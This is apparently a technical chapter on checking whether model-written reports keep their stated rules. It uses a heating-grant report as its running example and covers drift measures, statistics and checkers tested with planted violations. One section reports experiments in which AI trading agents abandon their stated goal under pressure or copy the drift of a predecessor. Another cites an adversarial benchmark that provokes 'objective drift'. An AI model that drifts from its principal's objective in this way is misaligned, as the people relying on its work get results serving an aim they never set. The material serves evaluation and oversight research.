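A model judge may accept the broad version. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, reports that leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported and were not very sensitive to qualifiers in the source paper. Testing each restatement on the decisive cases is safer. For example, the restatement "Projects had to serve at least 60% low-income homes" gives the wrong result for applications 11, 23 and 29, so it has lost E1.

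### Choices that reveal the objective

A replaced objective is harder to find because O1 doesn't determine the verdicts. Of the 200 checks on the heating report, 160 concern the other five clauses. A report could pass all 160 even if every choice those clauses leave open was made to reduce carbon instead of bills.

The test for O1 already compares it with a rival aim, saving carbon, on open choices such as grant conditions. The choices on which the two aims disagree are the decisive cases for O1. Rankings are often a better source of them than grant conditions, because they produce many comparisons at once. Suppose the report puts four of the applications it sends to the panel in order of priority, which R1 leaves open:

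| Application | Yearly bill saving per low-income household | Yearly carbon saving per home |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £410 | 1.4 tonnes |
| 14 | £350 | 1.9 tonnes |
| 26 | £290 | 1.1 tonnes |
| 31 | £220 | 2.3 tonnes |

Ranking by bills gives the order 5, 14, 26, 31, and ranking by carbon gives 31, 14, 5, 26. Of the six pairs these four applications form, both rankings agree on two, putting 5 and 14 ahead of 26. The other four pairs show which aim the report followed, because the two rankings order them differently. If the report's order is 31, 14, 5, 26, it matches the carbon ranking in all four.

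If the reviewer counted all six pairs, only 67% would contradict the stated aim, even though the report has switched to carbon completely. Leaving out the pairs on which the aims agree avoids that understatement. The order might still have another explanation, such as the report putting the largest projects first, so the reviewer should also read the reasons it gives.

A change of emphasis can show where to look for a replaced objective. The first 20 sections might begin with the saving on bills and the last 20 with tonnes of carbon, or a column for carbon might appear in a late ranking table. This is weak evidence, because the later applications may include more heat pumps. Comparing how the report treats two similar projects, one early and one late, helps to show whether the objective changed or only the material did.

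Each step towards a new objective can seem sensible. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one example, a search agent finds the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches about the same film. In the heating report, estimating carbon savings is a normal part of describing a project, but the objective has changed once those estimates determine the conditions and rankings.

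### Goal-drift experiments with trading agents

The most direct experiments on replaced objectives use agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. In 2025, Arike and colleagues introduced a simulation in which a model manages a hedge fund's portfolio. Its instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, and it then receives messages urging it towards another, such as reducing emissions. Several of the models they tested drifted from their original goal, and they identified the main cause as the models' tendency to repeat earlier patterns in the context.

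Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. No stock served both goals, so every investment revealed which one the agent was following. They measured drift at step *t* as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Bₜ

where S is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and B is the total budget. An agent with $8 million in profitable stocks and $2 million in low-emission stocks has a score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.2. Complete adherence gives 0 and a complete switch gives 1. The measure covers only the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to 0, which makes it possible to tell a slip from lasting drift.

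In the first test, the agents worked for 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions. In the second, each model took over a portfolio and message history from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and continued for ten steps. The goal of maximising profit remained in the instructions.

| Model | 30 steps under pressure | 10 steps after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Drifted | Supplied the drifted history |
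| Qwen3-235B; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift and generally increased it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both thinking | Almost no drift | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| GPT-5-mini; GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Consistently followed the stated goal |

Some agents stated the correct goal without acting on it. In a variant of the experiment, the agent had to reduce emissions until it reached a target, then switch to pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B recognised that the second phase had begun and bought profitable stocks with new money, but it kept its low-emission stocks because it had no explicit order to sell them. In the longest version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

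Clearer instructions helped GPT-5-mini in particular, which followed the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing investments. Some of the apparent drift therefore probably came from ambiguity about what the goal covered.

A second simulation gave much better results. The agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency queue, under pressure to treat the sickest first. The researchers counted inversions, or pairs of patients in the wrong order, as a share of all possible inversions. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. How far a model copies earlier drift seems to depend heavily on the task. Each stock-trading experiment used only ten runs, and each triage experiment used five.

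*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher failure rate under different conditions. The study tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, in conversations of up to four turns. GPT-5.4 played a user who adapted its pressure to the model's replies. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and it rated 67.7% of episodes unsafe in scenarios designed to cause "objective drift". Across all types of scenario, the unsafe rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures measure how well models resist a persistent adversary, so they can't predict how often a model abandons its objective when writing an ordinary report.

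### From agents to documents

The trading experiments and the ranking of heating applications both test the objective with choices where two aims conflict. Given the prompt result, an easy precaution would be to state in the report's opening that O1 governs rankings and grant conditions as well as the choice of projects. A carbon-based ranking would then clearly breach O1 rather than follow one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

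The handover results may apply to reports that several models write, or that one model continues from a draft. Replacing a weak model halfway through may not restore the objective if the new model imitates the earlier sections. This is an inference from the trading results, and the effect can largely disappear in other settings, as it did in triage.

The drift scores themselves don't transfer to reports. Agents in these tests received repeated messages against their stated goal, while a report's writer usually gets none. The closest equivalent in the heating report would be 40 landlords who all emphasise carbon savings in their applications, and none of these studies tested pressure that mild. The trading agents also had only two opposing goals, and every investment showed which one they were following. A report's explicit rules settle most of its conclusions, so far fewer of its choices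 reveal its objective.

An agent can sell stocks it shouldn't hold and return to a drift score of zero, but a report that returns to O1 in section 35 still contains the carbon-based conditions in sections 20 to 34 until someone revises them. A reviewer therefore still has to check the earlier choices, even if the final ranking is sound.

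## Measuring how adherence changes along the document

The checks described so far give a result for each clause in every section where it applies. Listing these results in section order shows where the document broke a clause and whether it later followed that clause again, which a total can't show.

### Adherence by position

Adherence by position is the share of applicable passages in one part of the document that follow a clause:

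A = K / N

N is the number of passages in that part where the clause applies, and K is the number of those that follow it. Suppose the report gets the cost test wrong in one of the first 20 sections and six of the last 20. T2 applies in every section, so adherence falls from 19/20 (95%) to 14/20 (70%).

The denominator matters more for a clause that applies less often. E1 applies in five sections of the first half (applications 3, 8, 11, 16 and 20) and three of the second (23, 29 and 38). If the report drops E1 in applications 3, 11, 23 and 29, each half has two breaches, but adherence falls from 60% to 33%.

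In some sections, the reviewer can't tell which rule the writer used. The reviewer should leave these sections out of both K and N and report how many there are. Counting them as correct would make a report look more faithful as its later sections became vaguer.

Section numbers measure position well enough if the sections have similar lengths. Otherwise, the number of words since the opening is better. If the system passes a running summary from section to section, the number of times it has updated the summary since the opening matters more than either.

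### A slip, a gradual decline or a lasting switch

The same seven errors can form very different patterns:

| Pattern | Sections with a cost-test error | Errors in sections 1–20 | Errors in sections 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | 4, 9, 15, 20, 26, 31, 37 | 4 | 3 |
| Gradual decline | 13, 22, 27, 31, 34, 37, 39 | 1 | 6 |
| Lasting switch after one slip | 12, 35, 36, 37, 38, 39, 40 | 1 | 6 |

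To tell the gradual decline from the lasting switch, the reviewer has to look at what follows each error, because comparing the two halves can't distinguish them. In the gradual decline, sections 35, 36, 38 and 40 still apply T2 correctly, but in the lasting switch no section after 34 does.

The content of the errors also helps distinguish a changed rule from a loss of accuracy. If all six late sections use a limit of £3,500, a new rule has replaced T2. If one section divides by the wrong number of homes, another leaves out installation costs and a third misreads £3,200 as £2,300, the report has become less accurate, but T2 has not been replaced.

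A section can reach the correct result with the wrong limit. Unless the section states its limit, only a decisive case, where the two limits give different results, shows which one the writer used. Suppose the report switched its limit from £3,000 to £3,500 at section 21, but only projects 22, 27, 31, 34, 37 and 39 cost between those amounts. The errors would then match the gradual decline in the table, although the rule changed only once. The reviewer should therefore plot the decisive cases separately from the rest.

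### What one report can settle

The reviewer has checked all 40 sections and found seven wrong, so the authority can decide what to correct without statistics. Statistics are useful for judging whether the system that wrote the report tends to get worse as it goes on.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small groups. It assumes that position makes no difference and asks how often seven errors would fall at least this unevenly by chance:

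1. There are 18,643,560 ways to place seven errors in 40 sections.
2. In 38,760 × 20 = 775,200 of them, six errors fall in the last 20 sections and one in the first 20.
3. In another 77,520, all seven fall in the last 20.
4. Together these make up 852,720 / 18,643,560, or about 4.6%.

This is the one-sided p-value, just below the conventional limit of 5%. It is appropriate only if the reviewer predicted before looking that errors would increase towards the end. If six early errors and one late one would have seemed equally interesting, the reviewer needs the two-sided value, about 9%. Testing several clauses weakens the result further. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one result this extreme could be as high as 21% even if position had no effect.

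Consecutive errors are much harder to explain as chance. If seven errors fell at random, at least six would be consecutive in only about 1 of 16,000 arrangements. But that calculation treats the sections as independent, when a single lasting switch can cause several errors. A switch at section 5 would have produced an even longer run. The run therefore establishes that the rule changed within this report, but it is weak evidence that the system tends to switch rules late.

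A report without errors can also be weak evidence of adherence. Suppose it follows E1 in all three decisive cases. If the cases were independent and the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)³. That chance is 5% when p is 63%, so even a system that dropped E1 in more than half of such cases could produce this result. Lowering this upper limit on p to 10% would take 29 decisive cases without an error, and lowering it to 5% would take 59.

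### Generating the report again

The authority needs more reports to learn more about the writing system. It can have the model assess the same 40 applications several times, in a different random order each time. Shuffling matters because the late applications may be harder. If most of the projects that cost just over £3,000 happened to come last, the model would make more mistakes near the end even if its tendency to err stayed the same throughout.

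The authority shouldn't count ten reports of 40 sections as 400 independent results. Sections of one report share a prompt, and an error in one can carry over into the next. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of results, m is the number in each report, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same report. With n = 400, m = 40 and an invented ρ of 0.2, the 400 results are worth about 45 independent ones for estimating the overall error rate.

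A simple solution is to treat each report as one observation. Suppose nine out of ten shuffled reports contain more cost-test errors in their second half than in their first. If position made no difference, either half would be equally likely to have more, and the chance of at least nine reports having more in the second half would be 11/1,024, or 1.1%. The two-sided p-value is 2.1%, which is much stronger evidence than the single report gave.

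Another solution is to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole documents rather than single results, so that related results aren't treated as independent evidence. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses this method, called a clustered bootstrap, to compare six models that received their instructions all at once or in instalments. Average adherence was 0.852 with all the instructions at once and 0.742 with instalments, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.096 to 0.126.

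The same caution applies to a run without errors. If 20 reports all follow E1 in their three decisive cases, that makes 60 successes. The upper limit on the error rate is 4.9% if all 60 are independent, but 13.9% if the three cases in each report always succeed or fail together. The correct limit is probably somewhere in between. Using different invented applications in each report would also test E1 on more than the same three projects.

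Averages over many reports can hide sudden changes. Suppose ten reports each abandon T2 permanently, one at section 4, one at section 8, and so on up to section 40. Their average adherence would appear to decline steadily from 100% to zero, even though each report's adherence dropped all at once. The authority should therefore look at each report's sequence as well as the average.

Stable results aren't necessarily good. When He and colleagues ran their base model ten times with a target of 16,000 words, it consistently stopped early, averaging 913 words with a standard deviation of only 174. Test reports should also be as long as the real one, because early scores did not reliably predict later ones in the editing experiments by Laban and colleagues. Ten reports on five applications each would therefore be a poor substitute for full-length reports.

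### Broken rules and missing sections

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, carried out one of the earlier tests of whether models follow instructions deep into a long text. They asked models for a diary, a year of menus, a skyscraper plan or a city plan, in versions of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each prompt combined three kinds of instruction:

- A single instruction applied to one place, such as an aerial gym on floor 34.
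- A range instruction applied to consecutive places, such as a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9.
- A periodic instruction applied at intervals, such as a small garden on every tenth floor from floor 20.

Llama 3.3 70B then classified each relevant section as containing the required item or not. Its classifications matched human labels in all 300 cases checked.

Models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on range instructions and much worse on periodic ones. Adherence declined noticeably after about 4,000 tokens. The published curves are smoothed averages, so they can't show whether individual texts changed suddenly. In one example, a model followed the single instruction to put an art gallery on floor 11 but later failed to follow the range instruction for floors 32 to 39 and the periodic instruction for every fifteenth floor.

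The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The way the researchers measured adherence is still useful, because it distinguishes breaking a rule from never reaching the section where it applies. These are the results for four models on the shorter version:

| Model | Sections completed | Instructions followed in the sections written | Instructions followed in the whole task |
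|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% |
| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 26.9% | 46.4% | 11.3% |

GPT-4o followed more of the instructions in the sections it wrote than GPT-4o-mini did, but fewer across the whole task. GPT-4o sometimes wrote only a few example sections instead of the full document. Phi-3.5-8x7B followed the highest share of instructions in the sections it wrote and the lowest share across the whole task. A model that stops early avoids the late sections, where adherence tends to be worst, so its rate for the sections it wrote can overstate how well it follows instructions.

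Wu and colleagues also compared their results with an established test of reading long inputs. Across models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000. A model's skill at finding information in a long text is therefore only a rough guide to whether it can follow instructions while writing one.

A more recent experiment shows why missing sections need their own count. He and colleagues asked models for documents of 5 to 500 sections and attached constraints to randomly chosen sections. The constraints fixed a section's first letter, required a particular keyword, or set the theme. In the 500-section task, 100 sections carried constraints, and no model produced more than 40 that met them. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 or 2025. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections in the 500-section task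 than in the 200-section one.

The researchers interpret this as a profound inability to follow instructions deep within a long text. But the figure is a count of correct sections, so sections a model never wrote also count as failures. Because one in five sections carried a constraint, a model that wrote only the first 200 sections and followed every constraint in them would be expected to score about 40, the same as the highest result.

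Early stopping was common enough to make this a serious possibility. No model completed a task of more than 50 sections as instructed. In a 100-section task without the special constraints, the nine models wrote between 2 and 45 sections on average. The results show that these models couldn't complete the task as required, but they don't show how often the models broke rules in the text they did write.

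For the heating report, the reviewer should first confirm that all 40 assessments exist. If the report stops after application 25, the reviewer should report 15 missing assessments and calculate adherence to T2 as the number of correct cost tests divided by 25. The authority needs both figures because it can ask for the missing assessments but would have to correct the wrong ones.

### Conversations of 50 turns

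Early stopping is less of a problem in a conversation, where each new message prompts a reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Its constraints came from real conversations and concerned the form of the answer, such as its style, format or length. It tested ten open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120B, and one proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

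A reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint then in force. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first and last turns:

| How the user gave constraints | Average fall across models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

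Part of the 63% fall occurs because three constraints are harder to meet than one. If a model had an independent 85% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet all three only 61% of the time. But accuracy after the third constraint was added was also lower than in conversations that started with all three, so adding constraints gradually seems to cause an additional problem.

When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then usually fell faster than before. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a constraint it has just received. This fits the idea that distance from the constraint matters, although the model also no longer had to follow the old one.

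Constraints dropping out of the context window can't explain all of the decline. Accuracy also fell when constraints changed at random, even though every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns. In the other conversations, the software dropped the oldest messages if the history became too long for a model, so some models may no longer have had the first constraint in context.

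In a separate test, the judge, GPT-oss-120B, wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers written to satisfy a constraint and wrongly accepted 0.7% of those written to violate one. If these error rates were the same at every turn, they would not create the decline. They would make it look slightly smaller, so a true fall of 40 percentage points would appear as about 35.

The curves average many conversations, so they can't show whether adherence declined gradually in each one. Kruthof found a sudden fall in a version of the same Gemini model, though on a different task. The constraints also differ from those in the heating report. A rule such as "write in capital letters" applies to every reply in the same way, while D1 requires the model to count the right households each time.

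### Distance, length and crowding

A late section is far from the opening and also belongs to a long document with many other demands, so *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026) measured position and total length separately. Total length affected adherence from the start of an answer. Further on, adherence depended almost entirely on how many words the model had already written, and the curves for answers of different lengths converged.

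If the same holds for the heating report, cutting it from 30,000 words to 14,000 would make little difference to how well a section 13,000 words in follows the clauses. *Instruction Capacity* suggests that the decline may be caused by the growing distance from the rules at the start of the prompt, but its experiments establish only the shape of the decline, not its cause.

*LIFT* (October 2026) tests crowding on newer models than the long-document tests above. It measures how well a model follows the constraints on one section as the number of constraints elsewhere in the document grows. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 both scored about 0.4% lower on average with each increase, or just over 1% lower at the highest of the four levels than at the lowest. The effect wasn't consistent, since Kimi K3's score fell by 0.9% per level in short documents but rose by 0.2% in long ones.

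That is encouraging for a report with six clauses, because it suggests recent models can handle additional rules elsewhere with little loss. But it doesn't compare early sections with late ones. A model could handle the extra rules well and still stop following D1 after 13,000 words. Shuffled reports from the model the authority uses would be a better guide than a curve from an older model.

### Contradictions in long stories

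Stories allow a related test, since a writer who has introduced a character's age or a law of magic should keep to it. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on o4-mini looked for passages that contradicted each other, including any that broke the story's explicit rules. The researchers divided the number of errors in each story by its length, then averaged the results.

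| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5-Reasoning wrote about seven times as much. Dividing errors by length accounts for that difference, but it can exaggerate errors in very short stories, where a single contradiction produces a high rate. The checker missed many planted errors in a separate test, so the true rates are probably higher.

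For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the two models for which the paper plots errors against story length, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, so the error rate per page stayed about the same. If the models became steadily less consistent as they wrote, a story twice as long would have more than twice as many errors. However, this comparison is between different stories, so it can't replace measuring early and late passages in the same story.

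Li and colleagues measured where contradictions occur in stories, and report that they cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through. Their average positions only partly support this. Of the seven types of error they list, only contradictions about absolute times (48.9%) and quantities (40.6%) have an average position in that range. Breaches of the story's rules average 39.4%, geographical errors 39.2%, memory errors 38.2%, confused names 34.4%, and shifts of perspective 12.2%.

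An average position near the middle of a story doesn't show that errors cluster there, because evenly spread errors would also average 50%. If the two conflicting passages fell at random and the later one always counted as the contradiction, the average would be 67%. All seven reported averages are below 50%, so the checker found surprisingly few contradictions near the end.

Some averages for individual models also rest on few cases. GPT-5-Reasoning has an apparently strong late effect for contradictions about absolute times, which appear on average 90.6% of the way through. Its published error rate implies only about 40 timeline errors in nearly 2,000 stories, and contradictions about absolute times are just one of the six kinds included in that total.

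The researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each candidate. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. In Qwen3-4B, average entropy was 1.07 bits over the whole text and 1.28 in passages with errors, a difference of 19%. In Qwen3-30B the difference was 12%.

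Li and colleagues propose using high entropy to trigger a check during writing. That seems plausible, but they compared the entropy of contradictions with that of the whole text. Contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which may be harder to predict than ordinary prose even when they are correct, so comparing wrong dates with correct dates would be a better test. Entropy might also miss a lasting switch from one figure to another. After a report has used the new figure, say £28,000, in several sections, the model could well assign it a higher probability than it did the first time.

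### When the checker misses late errors

The checker may have reported few late contradictions because it missed them, not because the stories contained few. The number of errors a checker reports is the true number multiplied by its recall, the share that it finds. Recall may vary along the text, for instance because a model reading a whole story is worse at comparing distant passages.

Suppose a set of stories contains more errors in each successive fifth, but the checker's recall falls at the same time. All the figures are invented:

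| Part of the story | True errors | Recall | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Second fifth | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Third fifth | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Fourth fifth | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| Last fifth | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Reported errors could peak in the middle of a story and then decline even as the story gets steadily worse, if the checker misses more of the later errors. Li and colleagues' results neither rule this out nor show that it happened, because they report recall for each category of error but not for each part of the story. Models may actually make fewer contradictions near the end of a story, where they often resolve existing events instead of introducing new facts.

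Checking the heating report one section at a time reduces this risk. The checker receives only the clause and one section, so the £24,000 limit is as close to application 34 as it is to application 3. Its recall could still differ if later sections tended to be longer or vaguer. When a model reads all 16,000 words at once, there is the added problem that some applications are much further from the clause than others. The authority would need to measure that model's recall at the start, middle and end of the report before trusting any trend it reported.

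## Testing the checker with planted violations

To measure a checker's recall, the authority needs a text in which it already knows where every breach is. Nobody knows this for the real heating report, so someone has to make such a text by planting breaches.

Until the authority has used this test to learn how often the checker catches real breaches, a result of "no breaches found" is no evidence that the report followed its clauses. A faulty program that printed those words for every document would give the same result as a perfect checker reading a perfect report.

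### Planting breaches in a clean text

The test has six steps:

1. Choose sections that a person has checked by hand against every clause.
2. Copy them and plant one breach in each copy, covering every kind of failure that matters.
3. Place the altered sections early, midway and late in the document, so that their distance from the opening varies.
4. Add controls, which are unaltered sections and sections with harmless rewording.
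5. Run the checker exactly as in the real review, and don't reveal which sections have changed to the checker or to anyone who confirms its reports.
6. Calculate recall and precision for each kind of breach and each part of the document.

The section on application 12 is a suitable starting point. It covers 80 homes at £2,400 each, 52 of them low-income (65%), and correctly recommends funding. The tester could replace one of its sentences with any of these:

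| New wording | Correct response from the checker |
|---|---|
| "In the survey, 58 households have under £28,000 a year after housing costs" | Breach of D1 |
| "Low-income households make up more than half, so the scheme meets the share test" | Breach of T1 |
| "The share of 65% is above the 40% required of small rural projects" | E1 applied outside its scope |
| "The scheme meets both tests and should go to the panel" | Breach of R1 |
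| "In the survey, 52 households have under £2,000 a month after housing costs" | No breach, because the limit is the same |
| "The landlord calls anyone under £28,000 low-income, but only the 52 households under £24,000 count here" | No breach, because the section rejects the landlord's limit |

The first breach also changes the number of households, because a writer who used £28,000 would have counted more of them. Only the breach of R1 makes the verdict wrong, so a checker that compared only verdicts would miss the other three. The tester should count a breach as found only if the checker names the right clause in the right passage.

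Suppose the tester plants 20 breaches of each of four kinds. The checker finds all 20 wrong verdicts, 19 wrong income limits, 15 loosened thresholds and 4 dropped exceptions. Its overall recall is 72.5% (58/80), but its recall for dropped exceptions is only 20%. The overall figure depends on the mix of breaches the tester chose, which may differ from the mix in the real report. A gap this large is realistic, since Fox and colleagues found that model judges detected added or altered facts in clinical notes far better than omissions.

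Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a checker finds all 20 planted breaches of one kind, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence. Testing four kinds of breach in three parts of the document, with 20 breaches for each combination, takes 240 planted breaches. A checker that reads one section at a time needs less testing by position, so the tester can use more of the breaches to test the hardest kinds. If the tester changes the checker's prompt after seeing what it missed, the next test needs new breaches, because the new prompt may work only on the old ones.

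### ConStory-Checker's test on 1,000 errors

ConStory-Checker is the program with which Li and colleagues counted contradictions in model-written stories. It uses o4-mini and works in four stages:

1. Separate prompts for five categories of error scan the story and extract passages that may conflict with others.
2. The model compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair as consistent or contradictory.
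3. For each contradiction, it records its reasoning, the quoted evidence with its position, and the type of error.
4. It writes a report in a fixed format, with the exact position of every quotation.

Breaches of a clause would mostly fall under world-building, where the prompt calls for actions that break the author's explicit rules, or factual detail, which includes mismatched numbers. The checker compares only the passages it extracts in the first stage, so it can't find violations in passages it missed.

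To validate the checker, the researchers had Qwen3-235B write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists looked for errors in the same stories.

| Category | Found by the checker | Checker's recall | Checker's precision | Found by the novelists, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual detail | 125 | 62.5% | 84.5% | 13.5 |
| Characterisation | 121 | 60.5% | 96.0% | 48.5 |
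| Timeline and plot | 120 | 60.0% | 81.6% | 40.5 |
| World-building | 114 | 57.0% | 91.2% | 18.0 |
| Narrative and style | 70 | 35.0% | 92.1% | 18.0 |
| All | 550 | 55.0% | 88.4% | 138.5 |

The checker made 622 reports, of which 72 matched no planted error. Some of those 72 may still have been real errors, because Qwen could also have contradicted itself by accident. In the main experiment, the checker reported an average of 0.27 errors per story by the same model, or 54 per 200 stories. The true precision may therefore be higher than 0.884. But every story in the test contained planted errors, so the result doesn't show how often the checker would flag a story without any.

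### What the novelists' result shows about expert reviewers

The novelists found 171 errors (17.1%) according to the paper's text, but an average of 138.5 according to its table. Both could be right if one novelist found 171 and the other 106, though this is a guess. The checker found at least three times as many by either figure. Only 66% of the novelists' reports matched a planted error.

Li and colleagues conclude that automatic checking is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgment, but the novelists' working conditions make that hard to accept as a general claim. The novelists were told to read every story in full, for $1 a story, and finished all 200 within two days. If the stories were about as long as those the same model wrote in the main experiment, which averaged 5,424 words, each novelist had nearly 1.1 million words to read. That takes 72 hours at 250 words a minute,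 not counting time to write down errors. Either the test stories were much shorter or the novelists skimmed them. They found far more errors of characterisation than of factual detail, as one would expect if they skimmed.

The task also differs from a review of the heating report because the novelists had to look for 19 types of error without a list of what each story had established, while the authority's reviewer has six clauses and knows which figures to compare. Fiction can contain deliberate contradictions, such as a surprise ending, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish these from errors. The nearest equivalent in the heating report is a declared amendment, so the controls should include one. Because a model planted the errors, some may have been too slight for any reader to object to, which would have lowered the scores of both the novelists and the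 checker.

The result is therefore weak evidence about experts who work from a clause list at a reasonable pace, but better evidence that hurried readers without a list miss most errors. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, by Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites psychological research that similarly found that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart. The authority can test its own reviewers by giving them the planted sections too.

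### Correcting the number of reported breaches

If the authority knows a checker's recall and precision, it can estimate how many breaches the report really contains:

real breaches ≈ reported breaches × precision / recall

Suppose a checker with ConStory-Checker's overall rates reports 12 breaches. About 12 × 0.884 = 10.6 of them are real. These make up 55% of all the real breaches, so there are about 10.6 / 0.55 = 19 in total, and the checker has probably missed eight or nine. The formula can't show where the missed ones are, so the authority needs a better checker or a second reading before it relies on the report.

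The estimate is rough because recall is also an estimate. If the 55% recall came from finding 22 of 40 planted breaches, its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 69%, and 12 reports could correspond to 15 to 27 real breaches.

Precision causes a further difficulty, because it depends on how common breaches are. The test stories had five planted errors each. In a document with very few errors, the same checker would make fewer correct reports but might make just as many false ones, so its precision would be lower. The false-alarm rate on the controls, meaning the share of clean checks that it wrongly flags, is more likely to stay the same. If *R* is the number of reports, *n* the number of checks, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the recall, then

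real breaches ≈ (*R* − *fn*) / (*r* − *f*)

With 12 reports in 200 checks and a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimate is (12 − 4) / (0.55 − 0.02), or about 15 breaches instead of 19.

The same recall also indicates how far to trust a clean result. If each miss is independent of the others, a checker with recall *r* has a (1 − *r*)ᵏ chance of missing all *k* breaches. At a recall of 55%, it would miss a single breach 45% of the time, all of three breaches about 9% of the time (0.45³), and all of seven about 0.4% of the time.

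Drift breaks the assumption that the checker's misses are independent. If the last seven sections all describe £28,000 as the limit in the same words, a checker that overlooks the change once may overlook it seven times for the same reason. The chance of a clean result could then be close to 45%. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against seven scattered slips than against one lasting switch that affects seven sections.

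### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Researchers have also planted contradictions in news and encyclopaedia articles, which are closer to reports than novels are. For *ContraDoc* (2023), Li, Raheja and Kumar had a model write statements that contradicted a news article, a Wikipedia article or a story. They then either added each statement to the document or replaced the original statement with it, and human annotators worked on the results. The dataset has 449 documents with one contradiction each and 442 with none. GPT-4 did best of the models tested and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable on contradictions that depended on nuance and context.

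Tan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to say whether each of these documents contradicted itself and to quote the conflicting sentences. It answered "yes" for 76% of the contradictory documents, but also for 40% of the clean ones. It quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents. In about 22% of them, it gave the right answer with the wrong evidence, so counting every "yes" would have greatly overstated its recall.

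The researchers also joined pairs of contradictory documents to make 224 longer ones, each with two planted contradictions. GPT-4o answered "yes" for 88% of these but never quoted both planted sentences. It quoted about two sentences per document, so it probably reported one conflicting pair and stopped. A checker that did the same with the heating report would make a drift across seven sections look like a single mistake.

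One remedy is to delete the quoted sentences and ask again until the model answers "no". This raised the share of documents in which GPT-4o found both contradictions from zero to 35%, but it quoted about eight sentences per document. Filtering those sentences in a final step cut the number to 2.5, but the share fell to 5%. Tan and colleagues consider the filtered version the best compromise. The heating authority would do better without the filter, because a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly but can't recover a breach that the filter has discarded. Asking about one clause in one section should largely avoid the problem.

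GPT-4o is an old model, and Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, provide newer figures. In October 2026 they published results for GPT-6 Sol on the same dataset. It missed 31% of the contradictory documents and flagged 13% of the clean ones. Compared with GPT-4o, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed somewhat more contradictions, although the two studies used different prompts. Its recall varied with the type of contradiction:

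| Planted contradiction | Recall of GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Negation or number | 90% |
| Content or fact | 71% |
| Perspective or emotion | 40% |

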